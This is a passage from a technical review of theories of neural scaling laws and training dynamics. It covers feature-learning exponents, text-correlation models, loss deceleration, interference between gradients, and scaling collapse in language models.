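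With fixed features, the loss falls with training time as t^−β. When the features can change, the exponent stays the same for easy tasks, those with β above 1. For hard tasks, with β below 1, it rises to

2β / (1 + β)

With β = 0.5, for example, the exponent for training time rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and for very hard tasks it nearly doubles. The features grow stronger during training, which speeds up learning of the remaining modes. If α is 1.5 and β is 0.5, training 1,000 times as long takes a network with fixed features 100 times further down its list of modes, and a network with changing features about 460 times further. The exponent for model size doesn't change, because in this model a network can strengthen the features it started with but can't acquire new ones.

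Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on networks of several layers. It predicted the exponents well when the networks learned wavy functions on a circle and when they learned to recognise a million computer-generated handwritten digits. On a set of five million small colour images, the loss at first fell as predicted but later fell faster, so feature learning can help more than the theory predicts. The theory covers squared error and plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with a different loss and usually with Adam.

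### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

Most of these models assume a power law in the frequencies, strengths or eigenvalues and derive another from it. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data need a power law. They made a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, so each point had about 13 neighbours. The training sequences were random walks on this network, in which each point is followed by a randomly chosen neighbour. All points and links were about equally common, so their frequencies did not follow a power law.

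Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the results better than exponential curves did, with a mean squared error about seven times smaller for size and 24 times smaller for data.

This is a problem for the simplest all-or-nothing account. In Hutter's lookup table, the error falls exponentially when items are equally common. But a model of random walks has to estimate probabilities, and those estimates improve gradually. Simply counting how often each point followed another would give an excess loss proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of tokens. After 100 visits to a point with 13 neighbours, noise in the counts would add about 0.06 to the loss there, and after 200 visits about 0.03. Bahri and colleagues derive the same exponent of 1 much more generally, for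 cases where only random variation in the training sample keeps a model from its best performance.

Noisy estimates alone would give exponents near 1, well above those of large language models, so the slow improvement on language needs another explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments with simplified language are harder to reconcile with the quanta theory. As they made the text simpler, the size exponent of two-layer transformers shifted steadily, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The theory predicts a size exponent of a and a data exponent of a/(a+1), so both should have moved. However, each measured exponent is an average over fits that differed considerably.

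### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues keep the power laws in the data but replace skills with distances between words. Tokens that are far apart in a text are less strongly correlated than tokens that are close together. Suppose the correlation at a distance of n tokens is proportional to n^−c. In a training set of D tokens, random coincidences produce false correlations proportional to 1/√D. The model can use tokens at a distance n only if the true correlation is larger than these, so the longest usable distance is proportional to

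D^(1/(2c))

Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. If the uncertainty that remains with n tokens of context, above its eventual floor, is proportional to n^−h, the excess loss falls as

D^−h/(2c)

The researchers measured h and c separately and fitted nothing to the scaling curve itself:

| Text | h | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short machine-written stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
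| WikiText (encyclopedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

For TinyStories, 100 times as much text lengthens the usable context about 14-fold and lowers the excess loss to 43% of its previous value. The measured learning curves agreed with both predictions over most of the range tested. The loss curves for different context lengths also nearly coincided after the researchers rescaled them with h and c.

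Like the solvable skill models, this theory adds up many thresholds, but here each threshold is the amount of data a model needs to use tokens a given distance back. A model needs about 58 times as much data to use tokens ten positions back as to use tokens one position back. The theory assumes that a model quickly makes good use of any context within reach, and the researchers confirmed this for distances of up to 12 tokens. Nobody can measure the uncertainty of text directly, so they estimated h from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave consistent values. Even with the largest training sets, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, so it is unclear whether the formula holds for models that use book-length context.

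### Overlapping features

In the one-layer model of Chen and colleagues, every feature has its own dimension. When they instead compressed 1,024 features into as few as 32 dimensions, so that the features overlapped, the loss in the middle of training fell with an exponent of about 1, whatever the frequencies of the features. For f = 1.1, the exponent without overlap is 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as many steps, compared with only twice as many when the exponent is 1.

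The researchers explain this by plotting the loss for each feature. Without overlap, common features improve first and rare ones much later, but when features overlap, an update that helps a common feature also changes weights that rare features use, and all the features improve together. If language models learned this way, asking which features they learn first would make little sense.

There are good reasons to doubt that language models behave this way. The researchers measured the exponent of 1 but have not derived it, and it appears only when the model's output passes through a function that sets negative values to zero. The arrangement of the overlapping features was random and fixed, whereas a language model learns its own. Measured exponents for language models are much lower than 1, and crosscoders and single-token losses both show that language models learn different things at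 very different times. Overlap might still bring the learning times of features closer together without making them equal.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, make a broader claim. They argue that the exponents of language models are the same for a wide range of data and architectures, and that only the coefficients depend on the details. They write the loss as

L = L₀ + A/T^(1/3) + B/m + C/l

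where L₀ is the irreducible loss, T is training time (the learning rate added up over all steps), m is the width of the network and l is its number of layers. They attribute the training term to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Its slopes become very small as the model approaches a confident prediction, which slows learning. The width term comes from interference between overlapping features. The depth term comes from layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors, as repeated measurements do.

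A network of width m and depth l has about N = 12m²l parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the loss falls as N^(−1/3). When each training step uses new text, the loss also falls as D^(−1/3) with the amount of data D. When a given budget is divided optimally, half of the excess loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. The formula may also explain why a network's proportions matter so little. For the Chinchilla models, the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

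The formula fits the published losses of the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models well, although the Pythia models cover too few sizes to test the width and depth terms strictly. A good fit with fixed exponents doesn't rule out other exponents, and Videau and colleagues fitted data exponents of 0.24 and 0.16 to the Farseer runs, depending on the formula. The predicted exponent for computation is 1/6, the same as in the solvable skill model with a = 0.4.

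Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much a model can learn from a limited amount of text, while Liu and Gore describe how fast it learns when new text keeps coming. They could both be right, even though Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 seem to contradict the claim that the data don't matter. If the number of steps limits pretraining, as Liu and Gore argue, developers could keep improving a model by reusing varied, high-quality text, which would help much less if the amount of text were the limit.

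### Joining skills and manifolds

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both pictures from one model of data. The model uses percolation theory, which studies how randomly placed pieces join into clusters, like puddles merging as more rain falls. The pieces are possible inputs, and neighbouring inputs belong to the same cluster if the same function gives the right answer for both. For example, requests for sonnets and requests for code would belong to different clusters.

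The structure depends on the share of possible inputs that belong to clusters. Below a critical share, there are many separate clusters, and each acts as a skill. Well above it, one giant cluster dominates, and the network has to approximate a single function on a manifold. At the critical share, the cluster sizes follow a power law. In six or more dimensions, percolation theory implies that this power law gives a = 1 and that each cluster has dimension 4. Brill thus derives a power-law distribution of skills, which the quanta theory has to assume.

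Learning within a cluster is gradual. The loss on a cluster stays flat until the network has a minimum amount of data for it, then falls as a power law, so there is no clear point at which the network has finished learning a skill. Either the number of clusters found or the accuracy within them determines the total loss, depending on whether clusters are easy or hard to fit. In the easy case, the predicted exponent for data is 0.5, higher than any of the estimates for Chinchilla. Brill takes this to mean that language models could still learn more efficiently from data, but the gap could equally mean that text doesn't have this cluster structure.

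Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters with a method that predicts each value from the nearest known example. The results matched the predictions, but Brill gave the method the distances between examples and the cluster each belonged to. A neural network would have to learn both. The theory also has no mechanism that pushes data towards the critical share. Brill suggests that people choose to train networks on data near that share because data far below it is close to random and data far above it is too hard to learn.

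### Measurements that could separate the theories

The models disagree about the exponents and also about how a single feature develops:

| Model | Size exponent | Data exponent | Progress of one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | a | a/(a+1) | Long delay, then a quick rise |
| Fixed features with a power-law spectrum | κ | κ | Gradual from the start, slower for weak features |
| Approximation on a manifold | 4/d | 4/d | No separate features |
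| Overlapping features | Not derived | About 1, for training time | All features improve together |
| Universal exponents | 1/3 | 1/3 | Not specified |

Measured exponents are weak evidence for or against discrete skills. Equal exponents for model size and data would count against the simplest skill theory, but competition between skills can also make them nearly equal, and the fitted values depend on the formula used. A more informative test would be to make rare skills more common in the data while keeping everything else the same. Skill theories predict that this would change the exponent, while Liu and Gore predict that it would change only the coefficient. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic and found that its loss stopped following a power law when all expression lengths were equally common, which points towards the skill theories. Nobody has yet run this test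 on a large language model.

The most direct measurement would follow single skills. Researchers could insert many invented facts or rules into ordinary text, all equally difficult but with frequencies that differ by a factor of up to 1,000. From closely spaced checkpoints, they could then calculate two quantities for each one: the time until the model has learned half of it, and the ratio

(time at 90% learned − time at 10% learned) / time at 50% learned

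If learning is gradual from the start, as in a one-layer model, this ratio is 3.2 at every frequency. For the S-curve of a two-layer model that starts from one millionth of its final value, it is about 0.3. In Brill's model, where a skill starts abruptly but improves slowly, it would be above 4 for an ordinary network. The researchers would have to calculate the ratio separately for each skill and each run, because an average over skills with different delays looks gradual even if each skill's curve is sharp.

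Comparing the half-learned times of rare and common skills would test the effect of overlap. In a model with separate features, rare skills should take much longer than common ones. If features improve together, the times should hardly depend on frequency. Adam also reduces the delay for rare skills, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with wider networks, which have less overlap. If the delays grew with width, overlap would be the likely cause of the shorter delays in narrow networks. If they stayed the same, the likely cause would be the optimiser.

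## How loss falls in larger and smaller models

Theories of scaling exponents mostly predict the final loss rather than how loss falls during training. A larger model could finish with a lower loss because its loss falls faster early in training, or because it keeps improving after a smaller model has nearly stopped.

### An early slowdown

Mircea and colleagues, whose fit of OLMo-7B's loss curve put most of its fall in the first 1% of the run, also trained six models of their own, with 14 million to 472 million parameters. Each trained for 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens, with a constant learning rate after the first 2,000 steps. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve looked like a steep straight line followed by a much flatter one. The researchers call the bend between them loss deceleration. The final loss is then approximately

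L_T = L_d × (t_d / T)^(r_d)

where t_d is the step at which the two lines cross, L_d is the loss at that point, r_d is the slope of the second line and T is the total number of steps. For most models, the formula comes within about 1% of the measured value:

| Model | Step of slowdown | Loss at slowdown | Later slope | Measured final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
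| 37M | 5,900 | 3.60 | 0.016 | 3.40 |
| 78M | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 285M | 5,300 | 3.14 | 0.025 | 2.87 |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

After the slowdown, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by 0.9% in the smallest model and by 3.6% in OLMo-7B. But most of the advantage of size is already present at the slowdown. The final loss is 3.86 for the smallest model and 2.74 for the 472M model. If the 472M model had the smallest model's slope after the slowdown, the formula would give it a final loss of 3.00, so about three-quarters of the difference comes from its lower loss at the slowdown.

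An ordinary scaling law would predict part of the increase in the later slope with model size. All six models trained on 137 billion tokens, which is about 9,800 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 290 for the largest, so the smallest was much closer to its lowest achievable loss. At 30 billion tokens, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives slopes of 0.036 for 14 million parameters and 0.051 for 472 million, a 1.4-fold increase, while the measured increase was 2.7-fold. The comparison is rough because the formula describes finished runs with a falling learning rate.

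The bend is also less abrupt in large models. In the fitted curves, the middle 80% of the change in slope takes a 2.4-fold increase in training steps for the 14M model and a 28-fold increase for OLMo-7B. Mircea and colleagues fitted the curves without a term for irreducible loss, and any power law that falls towards a floor above zero bends on logarithmic axes. The shape alone is therefore weak evidence of a change in how the model learns.

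The researchers also traced the larger models' lead to the first steps of training. The 37M model's loss was already 0.76 lower than the 14M model's at step 32, and it was 0.45 lower at step 8,192. They attribute the early lead to the larger gradients of larger models at the start of training, and conclude that this period establishes most of the lead at the slowdown. That conclusion is doubtful, because after 32 steps a model has probably learned little beyond which tokens are common, and a smaller model can learn the same thing slightly later. The lead at step 8,192 probably depends on different features.

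### Gradients that oppose one another

Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which a model can improve on some examples only by getting worse on others. Suppose "Good" is followed by "morning" in 60 texts and by "evening" in 40, and the model can't tell which kind of text it is reading. If the model gives "morning" a probability of 0.1, the 60 texts push the word's score up with a total force of 60 × 0.9 = 54, and the other 40 push it down with a total force of 40 × 0.1 = 4. At a probability of 0.6, learning stops because the upward force, 60 × 0.4, and the downward force, 40 × 0.6, are both 24.

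To measure this, the researchers recorded how the loss on each token changed between two checkpoints and calculated the interference

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

where Δℓᵢ is the change on token i. If four tokens change by −0.3, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.1, the changes add up to −0.1 and their sizes to 0.7, so D is 0.86. D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the gains and losses cancel completely. The change in average loss is

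|ΔL| = M × (1 − D)

where M is the average size of the changes, 0.175 in this example.

D, measured between one checkpoint and another with twice as many steps, rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during the slowdown. The factor 1 − D therefore fell from 0.5 to 0.05, which cut the improvement per doubling tenfold. M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 over the same period, which cut the improvement by a factor of only 1.5. Together, the two changes reduced it from 0.375 to 0.025.

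When D is 0.95, 47.5% of all movement in token losses is in the wrong direction. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the quanta theory, in which learning a skill leaves the loss on unrelated tokens unchanged. Some of the movement is probably random drift, because the learning rate stayed high throughout these runs. The S-curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to the losses on single tokens capture the main drop and smooth over such fluctuations.

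### Correlation and cause

The equation for |ΔL| is true by definition, so it can show that the slowdown consists mostly of cancellation but not what caused the cancellation. Mircea and colleagues looked for a cause in the gradients. The gradients of different tokens were already strongly opposed at the start of training and became most opposed at about the time of the slowdown. From then on, they predicted the changes in token losses well, so opposed gradients are a plausible cause of the opposed changes.

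Opposed gradients could still be a result of successful learning rather than an obstacle to it. In the "Good morning" example, the opposing gradients balance exactly when the model has learned the right probability. Once a model has learned everything it can from its current features, its gradients are always completely opposed, whatever slowed its learning.

Changing the optimiser gives a hint about cause. In a 144-million-parameter model, AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam, lowered interference after the slowdown and raised the later slope from 0.043 to 0.050. With the optimiser Muon, interference rose sooner and the slowdown came at about step 1,600 instead of 5,650. But changing the optimiser affects much more than interference, and the Muon run became unstable. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports related evidence from models learning to predict time series. In models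 that started from random weights, the gradients of different examples were barely aligned until between steps 64 and 256, when the loss began to fall. In models already trained on language, the gradients were aligned from the first step and the loss fell immediately.

A stronger test would change only the opposition between gradients. Researchers who train one network on several tasks already have methods for removing the conflicting parts of gradients. An experiment could apply one of these methods to a language model just before the slowdown and rescale each update to its original size. A control run would remove an equally large but random part of each gradient. If the slowdown came later in the first run but not in the control, opposition would be a cause.

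It is not yet clear how a larger model reduces the conflict. Averaged over all weights, the gradients were more opposed in larger models, yet the resulting changes in token losses cancelled less. Mircea and colleagues point out that larger models have more weights for which the tokens' gradients mostly point the same way. New features could also reduce the conflict. For example, a model that represents the time of day can raise the probability of "morning" in some texts and "evening" in others, so improving its predictions in one group no longer worsens them in the other. The measurements don't identify any such features.

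### Dominant and minor directions

Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, divide the effect of a small update into three factors:

fall in loss = learning rate × loss scale × network scale × spectral position

The loss scale is how strongly the loss responds to changes in the network's outputs, and it shrinks as the errors do. The network scale is how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. The spectral position shows whether the network is currently learning from dominant or minor directions. It uses the kernel of the fixed-feature theories, recalculated as the features change. The kernel's modes are patterns of change in the outputs, and a mode's eigenvalue is large if small changes in the weights produce that pattern easily. The position is

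Σ gₖpₖ

where pₖ is mode k's share of the total of all eigenvalues and gₖ is the share of the remaining error that lies along it.

Suppose three modes have 70%, 20% and 10% of the total. Early in training, 90% of the error lies along the first, 8% along the second and 2% along the third, so the position is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.08) + (0.1 × 0.02), or about 0.65. After the network has corrected most of the error along the first mode, the remaining error might be split 2%, 18% and 80%, and the position falls to 0.13. Calculating every mode would be far too slow for a large network, but the researchers can measure the other quantities from the gradients of individual examples and find the position by division.

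They did this for small models with the Llama 2 architecture, trained to predict either short stories or the pixels of small images. The position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in the smaller models, but kept falling in the larger ones and reached lower values. This suggests that larger models do better because they continue to learn from minor directions after smaller models have stopped, and not because of the dominant directions, which smaller models learn as well.

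The lower positions of larger models call for caution for two reasons. First, if a network's sensitivity is spread evenly over n directions, every pₖ is 1/n, and the position is also 1/n wherever the errors lie. A larger network that spreads its sensitivity more widely would therefore have a lower position even if it had learned nothing more. Second, the position also depends on how much gradients oppose each other. If the outputs for two examples depend on the weights in exactly the same way, but one output needs to be higher and the other lower, their gradients cancel, so the interference is 1 and the position is 0. The lower positions of larger models and the stronger average opposition in their gradients may therefore be partly the same finding.

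Further experiments address some of the alternatives. In image models, the order by size remained under muP, a parameterisation that keeps the strength of feature learning the same at every width. When the researchers trained only the last layer of a network, the position was lower if the frozen layers came from a trained network than if they were random. The network scale also grew in ordinary training, which offset about a factor of ten of the fall in position, but the scale stayed constant when the earlier layers were random and frozen. Learned features therefore seem to help a network use weak signals. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the mechanism would require interventions, such as holding the position fixed during training. They also leave open whether the modes correspond to meaningful features.

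An earlier study from the same group shows that the loss curve alone reveals little about such changes. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers of increasing width on a small dataset, and a small network on increasing amounts of data. The test loss fell with a scaling exponent of about 0.5 in both cases, but the kernel's effective rank, which counts how many directions take a substantial part in learning, mostly rose with width and fell with data.

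### Loss curves that coincide

For runs of suitable length, the whole loss curve has the same shape at every size. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters on images and on records of chess games. Each trained for the number of tokens that made the best use of its computation. They then rescaled every curve to

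ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

where x is the fraction of the run completed and E is the irreducible loss. The rescaled curves almost coincided, which the researchers call scaling collapse. When the learning rate fell to zero, the curves for different sizes differed less in the later part of training than the unscaled curves of one model with different seeds. Dividing each curve by that run's own final loss cancels much of the random variation.

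For a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from the scaling formula in a few lines:

1. At each point in a run, the loss is E plus the size penalty A/N^a and the data penalty B/D^b of the Chinchilla formula.
2. When developers choose N and D to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, the final data penalty is always a/b times the size penalty.
3. At fraction x of the run, the data penalty is x^(−b) times its final value, while the size penalty has not changed.
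4. Dividing by the final reducible loss therefore cancels N and leaves ℓ(x) = ((a/b) x^(−b) + 1) / (a/b + 1).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the reducible loss is 50% above its final value after a tenth of the run and 12% above it halfway through, at every model size. A falling learning rate changes the shape of the loss curve, but by nearly the same factor at every size.

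This derivation explains the collapse but not the power laws, which Qiu and colleagues assume. Any mechanism that produces the two penalties would produce the same collapse, whether or not it involves discrete skills.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves coincided when every model had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning rate schedule and the same optimiser timescale (the share of the run over which the optimiser effectively averages its updates). The Llama 2 models differ in tokens per parameter and optimiser timescale, and their curves don't coincide. In one of the researchers' own runs, a departure from the common curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss visibly rose.

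### Forecasts for any point in a run

In November 2026, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combined the common curve with a scaling law for the final loss:

L(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) × L₀ + Φ(x) × (E + αC^β)

C is the computation for the whole run, Φ(x) is the common curve, and L₀ is a fitted constant. Progress x starts after a short initial period, which the researchers also fit. Φ(x) is constant at a fixed fraction of training, so the loss at that point follows a power law in C with the same exponent as the final loss. The fitted exponent β was −0.091, so ten times the computation removes 19% of the part of the loss that depends on C, whether one compares models a tenth of the way through training or at the end.

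Bu and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 1.18 billion to 4.16 billion parameters, then forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its run. They also forecast the loss curve of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, from much smaller models and its first three checkpoints. The forecast was off by 0.34% on average and 0.68% at most over the other 92 checkpoints, which ran from the first quarter of training to the end. The law for the final loss came from Microsoft AI, so this forecast mainly tested the curve's shape.

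The same method works for other quantities. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, followed a common curve after a standard transformation. The overall size of the weights did too. However, different parts of the network had different curves, and the component that assigns tokens to experts was an outlier.

The forecasts hold only within a family of models trained by one recipe, with fixed tokens per parameter and a learning rate and weight decay that shrink as runs get longer. Bu and colleagues derive a formula for Φ(x) from convex optimisation, which treats the loss as bowl-shaped. But the derivation gives the same curve at every size only if one coefficient is equal across sizes, which they acknowledge is an assumption, so the law is better for forecasting loss than for explaining it.

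### Whether equal loss means equal features

Models can form the same feature at quite different fractions of their training runs even when their rescaled loss curves coincide. For the batch and context sizes that Bu and colleagues used, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives an onset for induction heads at about step 425, whatever the size of the model. With 20 tokens per parameter, that is 1.9% of the way through training for a model with 1.18 billion parameters, but only 0.3% for one with 7 billion.

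Comparing models at equal loss gives better evidence about features than comparing them at an equal fraction of training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) examined checkpoints of OPT, a family of models trained on the same text, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Models with the same perplexity made similar predictions for individual tokens, whatever their size. Perplexity also predicted their performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks.

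Xia and colleagues generated texts to which a small model gave a higher probability than a large one did. These were grammatical but made little sense, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". Early in training, models of every size gave such texts increasingly high probabilities. The smallest model remained at that stage, while the larger ones later learned to give them lower probabilities. This suggests that a larger model learns much the same things in the same order as a smaller one but gets further, though similar predictions don't prove that the internal features are the same.

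OLMo is a partial exception. Mircea and colleagues compared OLMo-1B checkpoints from after that model's slowdown with OLMo-7B checkpoints that had the same loss but came from before or during the larger model's slowdown. The smaller model usually did better on the tests. This may be because it had trained on more text by then and learned facts and skills that hardly affect average loss, or because the larger model's learning rate was still rising or near its peak. To separate these explanations, researchers could give both checkpoints a short final stage of training with a falling learning rate, match their losses again, and compare their features with a crosscoder.
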